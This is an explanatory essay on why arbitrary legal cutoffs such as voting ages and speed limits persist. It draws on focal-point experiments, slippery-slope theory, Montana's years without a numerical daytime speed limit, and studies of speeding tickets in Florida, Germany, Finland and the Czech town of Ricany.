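# Why arbitrary numerical cutoffs like legal ages and speed limits hold

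## What an arbitrary cutoff is, and five reasons it might hold

Many laws use cutoffs, which are points on a continuous scale where legal or practical treatment changes at once. An American cannot vote in a presidential election held the day before their eighteenth birthday, but could if it were held a day later. Other cutoffs include speed limits, drinking ages, the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory, the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests, and the amounts of computation above which the developer of an AI model has extra legal duties.

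These cutoffs are arbitrary in the narrow sense that no principle sets the exact number, even though there may be a good reason to have a cutoff. A person's judgement, for example, does not suddenly change on a birthday. Some arbitrary cutoffs last for generations. Others lose their force within a few years, or remain law while people work around them.

### The heap and the birthday

Philosophers call the underlying puzzle the sorites, from the Greek word for a heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, a million grains are, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that is not a heap into one. Each statement sounds true, but anyone who applies the third often enough ends up denying the second. Voting ages raise the same puzzle. A child of eight should not be allowed to vote and an adult of thirty should, but if none of the roughly eight thousand days between those ages makes the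 difference, there is nowhere to draw the line.

In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, a law review article on slippery slopes, Rizzo and Whitman trace the problem to vague words. "Heap", "bald" and "tall" have clear cases at either end and a gradient in the middle, and surely "mature" does too.

"Why 18?" can be a complaint that there is a line at all, when officials could test each person's maturity or let rights grow by degrees, or a complaint that the line is at 18 rather than some other age. A cutoff of 18 years and one month would have worked just as well, but people who confuse the two complaints often wrongly conclude from this that the law should not have drawn a line.

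The best-known defence of a line whose exact place nobody can justify is Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's dissent in *Louisville Gas Co. v. Coleman* (1928), in which three colleagues joined him. Kentucky charged a tax of 20 cents per $100 to record a mortgage if the loan ran for five years or more, so an otherwise identical 59-month loan was exempt. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the tax down as arbitrary.

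Holmes began with distinctions that nobody disputes, such as night and day or childhood and maturity. If the law may treat the extremes differently, somebody has to draw a line between them. Looked at by itself, the line seems arbitrary, and it could be drawn a little to either side almost as well. But because a line is necessary and neither logic nor mathematics can fix its position, Holmes argued that judges should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark".

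This is a very strong answer to why the line falls where it does, but a weaker answer to why there should be a line at all, because it takes the need for one as given. In Kentucky that need was open to doubt. The majority conceded that the state could fairly tax a short loan proportionately less than a long one, but objected to a sudden jump in the tax where a gradual increase would have done. Justice Louis Brandeis, in a separate dissent, described Oklahoma's more gradual tax, which started at 2 cents per $100 on loans of under two years and rose in steps to 10 cents at five years. That still meant four small cutoffs in place of one big one. Holmes saw a difference between large bond-backed loans that easily escaped other taxes and small loans to needy people who had mortgaged their houses, and he was willing to let the legislature use five years as a rough dividing line between them.

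Brandeis also listed numerical cutoffs that the Court had let stand. One inspection law covered mines with six workers but not mines with five. Another law required a washroom if 20 miners asked for it, but not if 19 did. Under an Illinois inheritance tax, an heir to $10,000 kept $9,700. An heir to $10,001 moved into the next bracket, paid the higher rate on the whole sum, and kept $9,600.96, which was $99.04 less.

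Judges can use Holmes's test to decide when to leave a cutoff alone, but the test does not explain why drivers, shopkeepers, rival governments, or the next legislature also leave it alone. Five mechanisms might explain why they do.

### Coordination and salience

A cutoff can hold through coordination when people gain more from using the same number as everyone else than from using the number they would have picked themselves. For example, two armies that both want to avoid a battle need one boundary between them, and each would rather accept a slightly worse boundary than fight over a better one. Such a cutoff lasts because nobody gains by abandoning it alone. The number doesn't have to be round, so a voting age of 17 years and five months would work for coordination if everybody used it.

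Salience explains why people settle on one number rather than a nearby one. Some options stand out because they are round, old, or first on the list. The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "focal point" for an option that people converge on without having agreed to, because each expects the others to notice it. Many writers now call it a Schelling point.

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, tested the idea on a sample he admitted was unscientific. He asked people to imagine meeting a stranger in New York City without having agreed on a place or time and with no way to communicate. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. The sample came from New Haven, Connecticut, which may explain the choice of station. When 41 people had to divide $100 into two piles the same way as an unseen partner, 36 split it evenly. When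 he asked people to name any sum of money, with a reward for matching, 38 of 41 named a power of ten.

Schelling thought that the same pull operates when people can talk and want different things. A car salesman whose rock-bottom price comes to $2,507.63 is practically inviting the buyer to knock off the $7.63. Precedent can also exert this pull. Within a few years of the Second World War, a number of Middle Eastern oil-royalty deals had converged on a 50–50 formula. Schelling's explanation is that a negotiator who has demanded 60 per cent can fall back to 50 and hold there, even if his best argument is "If not here, where?" He can't use that argument at 49, so if he retreats that far, he looks likely to concede more and the other side will keep pushing.

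If this is right, salient numbers should resist small changes, and when they do move they should jump to another salient number.

Later experiments have cast doubt on the theory. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich tested what happens to a focal point when the players' interests differ slightly. Two players, who never learn each other's identity, each choose X or Y. X stands out slightly because it comes first. In the equal version, each player gets $5 if they match and nothing if they don't. In the unequal version, a match on X pays one player $5 and the other $6, and a match on Y pays the reverse. Both still get nothing if they fail to match, so the sensible choice would be to ignore the $1 difference and choose X.

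*Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs* (Van Elten and Penczynski, 2019) reports the matching rates from the original 2008 study beside its own. In the 2008 study, randomly paired players matched 64 per cent of the time when payoffs were equal. A difference of ten cents, $5 against $5.10, lowered the rate to 38 per cent, worse than if they had tossed coins. When the larger payoff was $6 or $10, the rates were 46 and 47 per cent.

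Van Elten and Penczynski then ran the games again with 142 students in Mannheim and Heidelberg, and the rate fell from 93 per cent with equal payoffs to 49 per cent when the payoffs differed by the equivalent of four euro cents. Players worked in pairs and had to write a message to persuade their teammate, so the experimenters could see their reasoning. In the equal game, 48 of the 56 messages with some strategic reasoning started from the prominence of X. In the four-cent game only 9 of 92 did, while 70 started from the idea that people go for their own larger payoff. The size of the effect depends on the set-up, though. In a game with three slices of a pie, the same students matched 44 per cent of the time with one set of equal payoffs and only slightly less often, 37 to 40 per cent, with unequal ones.

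The weakness appears in Schelling's own figures. When he asked people simply to match on heads or tails, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails, so two of them drawn at random would have matched about three times in four. When heads paid one player $3 and the other $2, and tails the reverse, 16 of 22 on one side and 15 of 22 on the other chose heads, so a random pair with one player from each side would have matched 58 per cent of the time. He stressed correctly that this was better than chance, but the margin was much smaller than when the players only had to match.

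*Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games* (Parravano and Poulsen, 2015) found that higher stakes made people more likely to choose the salient option when payoffs were equal, but made no difference when payoffs were unequal. People can also fail to coordinate on an option that stands out. In *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points* (Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2024), students tried to choose the same name as one another from a list of three. When the list was two obscure American presidents and the Chinese city of Tianjin, 64 per cent chose Tianjin, the odd one out. When it was Lincoln, Washington and Shanghai, their choices split almost evenly, although 92 per cent of another group picked Shanghai when asked which item differed. A legislature choosing among 16, 18 and 21 arguably faces a choice like the second one, with several famous numbers and no obvious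 way to choose.

Hardly any legal cutoff has equal payoffs. Seventeen-year-olds, for example, would gain from a voting age of 17. These results are therefore strong evidence against the idea that a number holds just because it is round, but weaker evidence against the idea that it holds because it has been published. The players in the X and Y games were strangers who could not communicate and had only the options themselves to go on, whereas a legislature announces its number and everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Schelling ran a small test of the effect of an announcement. One player has lost $16 and another has found it, and they keep the money only if their separately written claims are compatible. A mediator suggests $11 for the loser and $5 for the finder, then leaves. All 15 people who faced this problem, eight losers and seven finders, wrote down the mediator's figures,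 though each side would have liked more. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that an announcement can lead people to settle on the same number despite conflicting interests, even when prominence alone cannot.

### Checking and knowing in advance

Easy verification means that almost anyone can tell which side of the number a case falls on. A bartender can read a customer's date of birth off a card, but not their maturity. Rizzo and Whitman describe this as inferring a vague characteristic from a sharper one, and most of the laws on Brandeis's list have this form, since an inspector can count miners, hotel rooms or miles of track. These counts are proxies, and they can stop matching the thing that mattered. A cutoff that depends on easy verification should fail when the measurement becomes difficult, or when people learn to change the measurement without changing anything else.

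Advance notice means that people know before they act which side of the number they will be on. This is the usual advantage of a rule, which fixes beforehand what the law forbids (driving above 75 miles per hour), over a standard, which leaves somebody to judge it afterwards (driving at an unreasonable speed). The two also differ in how much work they take to write and apply. Rizzo and Whitman cite the legal scholar Melvin Eisenberg, who argued that if courts reason consistently, people can work out which rules will govern a transaction before they enter it. A number makes that much easier, but it also makes it easy to comply by a small margin. A Kentucky lender who knew that the tax began at 60 months could write the loan for 59.

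### Pleading

The fifth mechanism is resistance to pleading, which means asking for an exception because one's own case differs only slightly, or harmlessly, from a permitted one. Each request may be reasonable, but the danger comes from granting one after another. Rizzo and Whitman call their model of how this goes wrong "sorites with precedent".

Suppose every possible request for an exception falls on a scale from 0, the clearest case for refusing, to 1, the clearest case for granting. Officials give the same answer to similar cases, meaning those less than 0.1 apart. The first applicant is at 0.95 and rightly gets the exception. The next is at 0.9, close enough for the precedent to apply, and the one after that is at 0.85. After seventeen such steps, the officials grant an exception at 0.1 that they would have refused outright if it had come first.

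The officials in this story judge each comparison correctly. Their mistake is to treat similarity as transitive, assuming that if A is like B and B is like C, then A is like C. An outsider can easily see the error, but an official who compares each file only with the previous one cannot, and no single case seems to justify the effort of working out the cumulative effect. The direction of the slide also depends on where it starts. If the first applicant had stood at 0.05 and been refused, the same habit would have led the officials to refuse stronger and stronger claims, eventually including excellent ones.

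A cutoff stops this by leaving the official nothing to compare. Rizzo and Whitman take the example of executing murderers with an intellectual disability. "Disability" is vague, so a legislature might allow execution only for murderers with an IQ of 71 or more. The court then reads the score instead of reasoning by analogy.

Rizzo and Whitman object to this remedy because the legislature can shift the rule by increments, just as the officials would have shifted their decisions. If people at 71 may face execution, why not people at 70, and then at 69? Because the number is arbitrary, the legislature may be less determined to keep it. Rizzo and Whitman suspect that a stopping point is more likely to last if people see a reason for it than if it is a bare number. In the abortion debate, for instance, the development of a functioning cerebral cortex is tied to a theory about what makes someone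 a person. Schelling, by contrast, thinks a stopping point need only be conspicuous.

Rizzo and Whitman discuss two ways to strengthen an arbitrary cutoff. A legislature can turn it into a presumption, so that an IQ of 70 counts as disability until somebody proves otherwise. A prosecutor then can't win by arguing that 70 is indistinguishable from 71, because that is no better reason to call the defendant normal than disabled, and the prosecutor has the burden of proof. The age of majority already works a little like this, because a minor in unusual circumstances can ask a court for emancipation. Rizzo and Whitman think that allowing such exceptions may even make an arbitrary number look more legitimate, but only as long as courts don't treat the exceptions as precedents, which would let the cutoff start sliding again.

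Lawmakers can also make the number harder to change than an ordinary law. A high-school senior born on 9 November may miss a presidential election in which a dropout born a week earlier can vote. If courts heard such complaints individually, the voting age might creep up or down. But the age is in the Constitution, so even a majority that wanted to raise it by a month would need an amendment. This makes it harder to attribute a number's survival to the five mechanisms, because the amendment procedure would have protected 19 or 17 and a half just as well.

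### Gandhi's pills

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) that the person who decides later may not want what the person deciding now wants. This is his reply to the obvious objection to all worries of this kind, which is that a bad later step can be refused when it comes.

Somebody offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1 per cent less reluctant to commit murder. He could do a lot of good with the money, and he would still be harmless with 99 per cent of his pacifism, so he accepts. The offer stands for as many pills as he likes. Suppose he is comfortable with losing 5 per cent of his pacifism but no more, so he plans to take five pills and stop. After the fifth, though, he is at 95 per cent and comfortable with falling to 90. At 90 he will be comfortable with 85, and he eventually becomes a killer without having chosen to at any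 step. Alexander's solution is for the original Gandhi to bind himself before he starts. He can swear to take only five pills, or give his most valued possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth.

This works only under three conditions. Gandhi has to see the whole slope before he takes the first pill, because at 95 per cent he would be willing to build his fence at 90. Whatever enforces the fence has to be something the pills don't affect. An oath is useless if his respect for oaths fades along with his pacifism, and a friend is useless if a still fairly mild Gandhi can persuade him to allow one more pill. Each step also has to change what the chooser wants. That is a stronger condition than any in Rizzo and Whitman's chain, where the officials' values stay the same and only the stock of precedents grows. A legislature might meet this condition if relaxing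 a limit creates voters or businesses that want it relaxed further, but that won't always happen.

The number five is as far as the original Gandhi was willing to go, and the penalty keeps him there, so it isn't a focal point either. Salience matters more in an everyday example from the same essay. Alexander is playing a computer game in the evening and means to stop at midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes seem worth it, and at 12:10 they seem worth it again. If he thinks of the choice as midnight or 12:10, he will keep playing. But 12:10 is not a natural stopping place, so the real alternative to midnight is playing until dawn, and that is frightening enough to get him to bed. The reasoning is the same as in Schelling's example of 50 and 49 per cent, except that here one person is bargaining with himself.

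Alexander extends the idea to groups that defend a common line because each fears being next. His example is free speech, where tolerating a ban on Holocaust denial would supposedly leave nobody sure which other opinions were safe. Yet several European countries have had such a ban for years without sliding into wider censorship. His guess is that tradition has turned the exception into a defensible line of its own, or that the exception is so obvious that nobody feels threatened by it. One exception therefore need not bring down a rule, and anyone who warns that it will has to explain why the next case would be hard to tell apart from this one.

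### Four ways to hold

A cutoff can hold in four senses. The first is that people obey it, which means little unless the cutoff is binding, that is, unless it stops somebody from doing something they want to do and are able to do. Drivers would obey a speed limit of 300 miles per hour because their cars can't go that fast. The second is that officials apply the number without exceptions. Either of these can be true without the other; for example, many drivers may exceed a limit that courts always apply. The third is that the number stays where its makers set it, and the fourth is that it still tracks the harm they meant to limit.

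The last of these can fail while the others seem to hold. The usual warning sign is bunching, where many cases fall just on the favourable side of the cutoff. Suppose that Kentucky's tax had survived and every lender in the state had switched to 59-month loans. Lenders would have obeyed the number, clerks would have applied it exactly, and the legislature would have had no reason to move it, but it would no longer have separated money-market loans from loans to families borrowing against their houses.

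## Speed limits: Montana without a number, and the margin above the posted one

Montana dropped its daytime speed limit in December 1995 and brought one back in May 1999. The roads and most of the drivers stayed the same, so those three and a half years are a rare chance to see the effect of a numerical limit.

Regulating speed without a number was an old idea. Connecticut became the first state to set a maximum speed in 1901, at 8 miles per hour in cities. But the Uniform Vehicle Code, a model traffic law that first appeared in 1926, contained a "basic rule" requiring drivers to keep to a reasonable and prudent speed, according to the National Academies. Montana enacted its own version in 1955. The federal government added a numerical limit in the 1970s to save fuel, and when Congress repealed it, Montana returned to the basic rule. It was then the only state without a daytime numerical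 limit for cars and light trucks, according to the Deseret News.

Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* (1997), drivers could go no faster than was "reasonable and proper under the conditions". The conditions included the traffic, the brakes, the weight of the vehicle, the grade, width and surface of the road, and the view ahead. The same section still set numerical limits of 25 mph in towns and, at night, 65 on completed interstates and 55 elsewhere. The start of night was also a fixed cutoff, half an hour after sunset, so a driver on a two-lane highway could go any reasonable speed one minute and be limited to 55 the next.

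### Eighty-five on Highway 200

At about 8 a.m. on Sunday, 10 March 1996, Rudy Stanko drove a nearly new Camaro past a highway patrolman, Kenneth Breidenbach, in rural Garfield County. Breidenbach followed him for about eight miles, clocked him at a steady 85 mph, and gave him a ticket. Two juries convicted Stanko, and he appealed.

The Montana Supreme Court's *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998) sets out the facts on both sides. It was daylight, the road was dry, and in those eight miles only a couple of vehicles came the other way. The Camaro's tyres looked brand new. But the road was narrow and had no shoulders, hills and curves hid parts of it, and frost had heaved the surface in places. Stanko, who was 50 at his trial, testified that he drove 50,000 miles a year and had never had an accident, and that he had been extra careful that morning because he knew a patrolman was behind him.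 Breidenbach thought 85 was too fast for that stretch, but gave no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable.

Montana's attorney general, Joseph Mazurek, couldn't give a number either. The judges asked him about an easier case, in which someone drives a new car with good brakes and steering on a clear day, on a dry interstate with light traffic. They asked how fast that driver could go and be sure of not breaking the law. Mazurek answered, "It depends," and said the factors were the place, the officer's discretion, and the driver's own judgement. He also confirmed that Montana had about 190 patrol officers on the road, and that none had guidelines on the exact speed at which a violation began.

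In December 1998 the court struck down the speed provision by four votes to three. Justice Terry Trieweiler, writing for the majority, objected that ordinary drivers could not know in advance what speed would make them offenders, and that the legislature had left the basic policy question of how fast is too fast to the police, judges and jurors in each case. The statute listed the relevant conditions but gave no weights for them. Working out a safe speed for Stanko's stretch of road would have meant calculating sight distances and stopping distances, which highway engineers do before a limit is posted. The ruling did not affect the separate laws against careless and reckless driving.

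Chief Justice Jean Turnage replied in dissent that Montanans had apparently understood the basic rule well for 43 years. But for roughly two decades of that time the same roads had a federal speed limit, and few drivers then can have needed to ask what the basic rule allowed. Justice Jim Regnier, joined by Justice Karla Gray, had a better argument. He stressed the road's steep hills and sharp curves, and the field entrances that ranchers used to take hay to their cattle. Breidenbach had testified that at 85 mph Stanko could not have stopped for something just over a hill. Regnier thought that speed was plainly unreasonable on this road, and that someone who plainly breaks a law has no standing to complain that it is vague for other people.

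Regnier's argument is the sensible answer to the sorites. A vague word still has clear cases, and a court shouldn't throw the word out because it also has unclear ones. But it needs Stanko to be a clear case. Two juries and three judges thought he had broken the law, or at least that he had no business challenging it, while four judges thought a driver in his position could not have known. That is about what one would expect of a case somewhere in the middle. The clear ones were higher up the speedometer. Brown, in *The Legendary Montanabahn*, a newspaper column looking back at the episode, recalls that the court upheld two other tickets of Stanko's, for 117 and 121 mph, as reckless driving. (Brown puts the ticket that the court threw out at 102 mph, but the opinion says 85.)

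The case is also unusually good evidence about advance notice, because Stanko agreed with Breidenbach's measurement that he was doing 85. The speed was easy to measure accurately, but that didn't settle whether he had broken the law, since there was no number to compare it with. Stanko could also properly argue under the basic rule that his tyres were new, his record was clean and the road was empty, none of which would have been a defence under a limit of 75.

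### The number comes back

Montana was moving towards a numerical speed limit before the court ruled. The legislature had rejected one in 1997, but The Christian Science Monitor's *Montanans may put on the brakes, after all* reported that by the end of 1998 polls showed overwhelming support for a limit and the state House planned to reconsider it. Average speeds were still climbing, and the Highway Patrol had put up billboards near the state border telling drivers hoping to go fast that Montana did have a speed limit.

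Colonel Craig Reap, who ran the patrol, told the newspaper that most people wanted a clearer definition of how fast "they, and those around them" could drive. The concern about other drivers is a matter of coordination rather than fair warning. A driver deciding whether to overtake has to guess how fast the other cars are coming, which is harder when each driver has their own idea of a reasonable speed. Brown mentions a patrol colonel who described fast drivers tailgating, making rude gestures, and sometimes pulling over for a fistfight. Barry Stang, a state senator who had opposed a numerical limit in 1997, changed his mind after what he called two years "on the road with crazies". These are only anecdotes, and Reap thought that most motorists drove sensibly without a number. The people his officers ticketed had typically been going far faster than the traffic around them. So the standard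 seems to have worked well enough for most drivers, but not for a minority who either read it differently or had come to Montana to see how fast their cars would go.

New limits took effect on Memorial Day weekend in 1999. The Deseret News reported them as 75 mph on interstates, day and night, and 70 by day and 65 after dark on most two-lane roads. The interstate limit rose to 80 in 2015, according to *Reasonable and Prudent*, an article from STLE, a society of lubrication engineers. Salience would predict a jump from one round number to another, but this is a weak test because American speed limits come in multiples of five anyway.

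Reason's *I Can't Drive 65* quotes the writer Walter Kirn, a Montanan, who remembered driving more consciously under the basic rule than he ever had, because he had to think about the conditions. Once the signs went up, he treated 75 as "a new minimum", in rain or sun. Kirn is one driver, writing years later, but under any numerical limit, drivers who watch the number may stop watching the weather and the state of the road. Montana law guarded against this on paper, since even where the 1997 code had a number, driving within it was lawful only when no special hazard called for a lower speed.

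### Did people die for lack of a number?

Both sides of the argument have used Montana's road deaths. The Christian Science Monitor reported 215 deaths in 1995, when the federal limit was in force for almost the whole year, then 198 in 1996, 261 in 1997, and at least 223 in 1998. The Deseret News put the 1997 figure at 265. Campaigners for a limit pointed to the rise in 1997, which did a good deal to persuade the public.

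But the law was the same in 1996 and 1997. Since 1996 was the best of the four years and 1997 the worst, something besides the law must have changed between them. Deaths then fell in 1998 even though average speeds were still rising, which counts against the idea that the harm built up over time as word spread and people came from elsewhere to drive fast.

The numbers are also small. If 215 deaths a year is the normal level, chance alone will typically move the total by about 15 in either direction (the square root of 215), and by somewhat more in practice because a single crash can kill several people. The fall in 1996 and the figure for 1998 are both within that range or close to it. The 1997 figure is about three times that far from 215, too far to attribute comfortably to chance, although the worst year in any series will look extreme when picked out afterwards. Deaths over the three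 years without a daytime limit averaged about 227, or 6 per cent more than in 1995. With only one year as the baseline, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

Opponents of speed limits claim the opposite. The blog post *montana no speed limit safety paradox* (2010) repeats a claim that fatal accidents fell to a record low in the five months after the court's ruling, when Montana had no enforceable daytime speed law, and began to rise again once the limits returned. Those five months ran from late December to late May. The limits returned on the weekend that opens the American summer driving season, when accidents would be likely to rise under any law, so the claim means little unless it compares the same months in different years. Even then, the 1995 rate would produce about 90 deaths in five months, and that count could vary by 9 or 10 through chance alone.

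Neither side had a control. The national death rate per mile was falling to its lowest level since 1966, so a flat total in Montana might conceal some harm. The totals also include deaths at night and in towns, where Montana had numerical limits throughout. A fair test would compare daytime deaths per mile on Montana's open roads with those in, say, Wyoming and the Dakotas. The Christian Science Monitor mentions a Montana State University study that found no major correlation between rising speeds and either highway deaths or accident rates. It also reports that deaths in California rose 9.7 per cent on roads where the limit went from 65 to 70. Curt Rissmann, the data specialist at Montana's own Highway Patrol, said in an interview years later that it was unclear whether higher speeds had caused the fatal accidents of that period. On this evidence he was right, and Montana's experience is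 much more useful as evidence about notice than about safety.

### Paying once or paying every time

The Montana judges considered whether the basic rule was fair to drivers, while economists of law tend to ask what such a rule costs to run. In *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow treats the difference between a rule and a standard purely as one of timing and compares their costs.

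Deciding beforehand takes more work at the start, because somebody has to do the studies, but it saves everyone work afterward. Drivers read a sign instead of predicting what a jury will think, and a court compares two numbers instead of hearing evidence about frost heaves. Kaplow also expects people to obey a rule more closely. Under a standard, some drivers will drive needlessly slowly for fear of a ticket, and others will speed because they wrongly believe no officer would object. The state does the extra work of writing a rule once, but the rule saves work each time the situation comes up, so rules suit frequent conduct and standards suit conduct so varied that any one situation is rare.

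Suppose, as an invented example, that choosing a numerical speed limit costs a state $1 million more than telling drivers to be reasonable. The posted number saves drivers guesswork worth 4 cents a trip. It also saves $100 in officers' and court time per ticket, which is 5 cents a trip if there is one ticket for every 2,000 trips. At 9 cents a trip in total, the number pays for itself after about 11 million trips. That takes six weeks if the state's drivers make 100 million trips a year, but 111 years on a remote road that carries 100,000 trips a year.

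The trips have to be alike as well as frequent. A single number will sometimes be wrong, forbidding a speed that was safe or allowing one that wasn't. Suppose each mistake that an officer using judgement would have avoided costs $1 on average. If 2 trips in 100 involve such a mistake, the mistakes cost 2 cents a trip, the saving falls from 9 cents to 7, and the number pays for itself after about 14 million trips. If 10 trips in 100 do, the mistakes cost 10 cents a trip, so the state loses a cent on every trip and its total loss grows with traffic.

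Speeding is a very good candidate for a rule on Kaplow's account, since people do it constantly and in much the same way. But Kaplow separates when a law is decided from how precise it is. Lawmakers can write a very detailed rule in advance, and Montana's 1999 limits already differ by type of road and time of day. So his analysis gives a reason to fix the law beforehand, but not to fix it at one number, let alone at 75 rather than 74.

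It also suggests that Montana might have fixed the problem without a new statute. Kaplow is concerned with how much people can work out in advance, whatever the wording of the law. A court decision that 80 was lawful on a dry, empty interstate, or a published instruction to the 190 officers, would have turned part of the standard into a rule, but neither existed. Kaplow wonders why legal systems so often wait for precedents to pile up when they could announce a rule at the start, since everyone lacks guidance in the meantime. In Montana, the precedent that finally came struck down the standard.

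### What the officer writes down

A posted numerical limit leaves drivers much less to argue about in court. They can still argue with the officer who stops them, and the officer can grant an exception in seconds. By contrast, a judge asked to waive an age limit will usually refuse to consider the individual case.

Goncalves and Mello (2018), in *A Few Bad Apples?*, studied speeding tickets that the Florida Highway Patrol issued between 2005 and 2015. In Florida the fine rises by about $75 when the speed on the ticket goes from 9 to 10 mph over the limit. The officer usually has a radar reading but can write down a lower speed. Their summary for a general audience, Econofact's *What Drives Racial Differences in Speeding Tickets?* (2021), reports that more than 30 per cent of the drivers got tickets for exactly 9 mph over. Fewer than 1 per cent of tickets were for 8 or 10 over.

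This extreme bunching comes from the officers, not from drivers who know the fine schedule and hold their speed just below the jump. Goncalves and Mello found that about a third of the officers hardly ever wrote a ticket for 9 over, and that their tickets showed no bunching at all. If drivers had been choosing that speed, these strict officers would have caught them at it too. A chart of chips designed to sit just under an export limit might look much the same, but there the bunching comes from the manufacturers, who are subject to the limit, rather than from its enforcers.

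The researchers also used the strict officers' tickets to measure discrimination. The records show only the speed written on the ticket, not the radar reading. But drivers' characteristics did not predict whether they would meet a strict or a lenient officer at a given place and time, so the strict officers' tickets show roughly how fast everybody had been going. Among white drivers, 34 per cent of tickets were for 9 mph over the limit, against 25 per cent among minority drivers. Black and Hispanic drivers were going about 1 mph faster on average when stopped, far too little to account for the gap. In the researchers' model, 83 per cent of the gap within a given area would vanish if officers treated minority drivers as they treated white ones.

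For 42 per cent of officers, leniency depended on the driver's race, and removing the worst 5 per cent of officers would have changed little. Part of the statewide disparity arose because the strictest officers tended to work in counties with many minority drivers. In a simulation, reassigning officers so that minority drivers met lenient ones more often closed almost the whole gap.

The Montana court feared that a law without a number would lead to arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement, but Florida officers discriminated by race even though their state's law set numerical thresholds. They also gave discounts based partly on whether a driver seemed likely to contest the ticket in court, which is a fairly clear case of pleading, but this did not explain the racial gap.

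The posted number still affected what officers could do. In Montana, each officer in effect decided what the limit was. A Florida officer starts from a measured speed and chooses whether to write a lower one on the ticket. Nearly all officers who do so choose a speed just below the point where the fine increases. A driver who stays within the posted limit doesn't have to worry about the officer's mood, at least as far as speed is concerned.

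Leniency over individual tickets doesn't push the speed limit up, because a reduced ticket sets no precedent. The next driver can't cite it and most likely never hears of it, and the officer who wrote it can be strict an hour later. Thousands of drivers a year can therefore talk their tickets down to 9 mph over the limit without changing the limit itself. In Rizzo and Whitman's chain of exceptions, by contrast, each exception becomes a precedent for the next.

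Tolerance that applies to everyone is different, because drivers can learn to expect it. Florida's fines begin at more than 5 mph over the limit, but Goncalves and Mello think officers seldom stop anyone for less than 10 over. The same road therefore has three thresholds: the posted limit, the speed at which fines begin, and the speed at which officers usually start stopping drivers.

### Cameras, and the pull of the posted number

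Drivers caught by speed cameras have no roadside conversation with an officer, so camera records show what drivers do by themselves. In *Bunching on the Autobahn?*, Traxler, Westermaier and Wohlschlegel (2017) examined 154,970 camera tickets from stretches of German motorway with a limit of 100 km/h. Even there, enforcement began some way above the posted limit. The authorities round the camera's reading down, subtract 3 per cent, and round down again. In 86 per cent of camera sessions, the police pursued only drivers whose adjusted speed was still 116 km/h or more, because small fines were not worth the cost of collecting.

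German penalties go up in steps. Under the fines in force from February 2009, a driver 20 km/h over the limit paid €30, while one who was 21 over paid €93.50 and got a penalty point. Drivers seem to know this. In a survey of about 1,000 licence holders, roughly half put each of five steps at exactly the right speed. They apparently remembered the amounts less well than the cutoffs. Four years after the 2009 increase, the typical respondent still expected fines closer to the old ones.

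They acted on it too, a little. Traxler and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the distribution of speeds and checked whether more drivers than it predicted were travelling just below each step. They found 36 per cent more at the step 25 km/h over the limit and 42 per cent more at 30 over. The second figure is less certain because the rounding procedure creates a false spike near that step, which they had to estimate and remove. There was no bunching at 40 over and beyond, perhaps because people who drive that fast don't expect to meet a camera. The effect is modest compared with Florida's, which makes sense, since a driver has to hit the right speed with an imprecise speedometer, while an officer in Florida only has to write down a 9.

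Finland has a much larger jump in fines, and drivers there ignore it. Kaila (2026) studied it in *How Do People React to Income-Based Fines?*, using police camera records linked to tax data. Finnish drivers pay a fixed fine of €140 to €200 for speeding by up to 20 km/h. Above that, the fine depends on income and has no ceiling. Crossing the threshold raises the fine by about €50 for the lowest-earning quarter of drivers and about €500 for the highest-earning quarter. In 2019, the ice hockey player Rasmus Ristolainen had to pay about €120,000. Kaila found no excess of drivers just below the threshold, even among high earners, who should cluster there if published penalties were enough to guide people.

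Kaila found that drivers caught just above the step, whose fines were about €200 larger on average than those of drivers caught just below it, were 15 per cent less likely to reoffend in the next six months. The difference was no longer statistically significant after a year. The larger fine seems to have surprised drivers. If they had known about the step and just not bothered to watch for it, the fine should have taught them nothing. Kaila suggests that drivers simplify a complicated schedule into a rough idea that going faster costs more, and so never notice the jump.

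Finland and Germany both publish their penalties, and a court would probably say that both give fair warning. The German steps are the same for everyone, and about half of drivers know where they fall. The Finnish step differs from person to person, under a formula that includes monthly income and the number of dependants. Putting a number in a statute lets people find out the penalty in advance, but they are likely to know it only if the rule is simple or they have experience with it.

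Many drivers exceed the posted limit. In Ricany, a commuter town outside Prague, measurements in 2013 suggested that 30 per cent of cars were over it. The German research also gives little support to the idea that drivers choose a speed simply because it is posted. Besides the ticket data, Traxler and colleagues had some 290,000 speed readings from single-lane roads, covering law-abiding drivers as well as speeders, and found no bunching at the limit of 100 km/h.

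Ricany later installed cameras, and *Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2020) tracked more than a million cars that passed them over several years. The police ticketed only cars going more than 14 km/h over the limit, and did not disclose this threshold. Cars just above and just below it were otherwise much alike, so comparing them showed the effect of a ticket. A ticket reduced the average car's share of trips above the limit from 30 to 20 per cent and its chance of getting another ticket by 70 per cent, with no sign of backsliding after two years. More than doubling the fine, from about $40 to about $85, had little further effect.

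After a ticket, most of the trips that left the speeding range moved to just below the posted limit. A driver who worked out the real threshold could have driven 13 km/h over the limit and never paid another fine. Ticketed drivers learned that the authorities enforced the posted limit and went back to it, although the real threshold was higher. The exceptions were drivers who later got a second ticket. They had slowed down only modestly after the first, as if trying to find the threshold.

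So the posted number does anchor behaviour, but mainly for drivers who have recently had reason to think it matters. Most drivers in the German readings had no such reason, because going slightly over the limit cost €10 at most and usually nothing.

Dušek and Traxler think that keeping the tolerance secret helps, because a published one would become the new limit. This secrecy differs from the vagueness that the Montana court objected to, because drivers in Ricany still knew a speed at which they were safe from a ticket. They were unsure only how much faster they could drive before getting one. In Montana, the attorney general could not name a safe speed even for a new car on a dry and nearly empty interstate.

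## The age lines at 18 and 21

People can't change their date of birth to meet an age limit the way a driver can slow down to meet a speed limit. Age limits are also far older than speed limits, and the two most familiar ones, 21 and 18, both have partly military origins.

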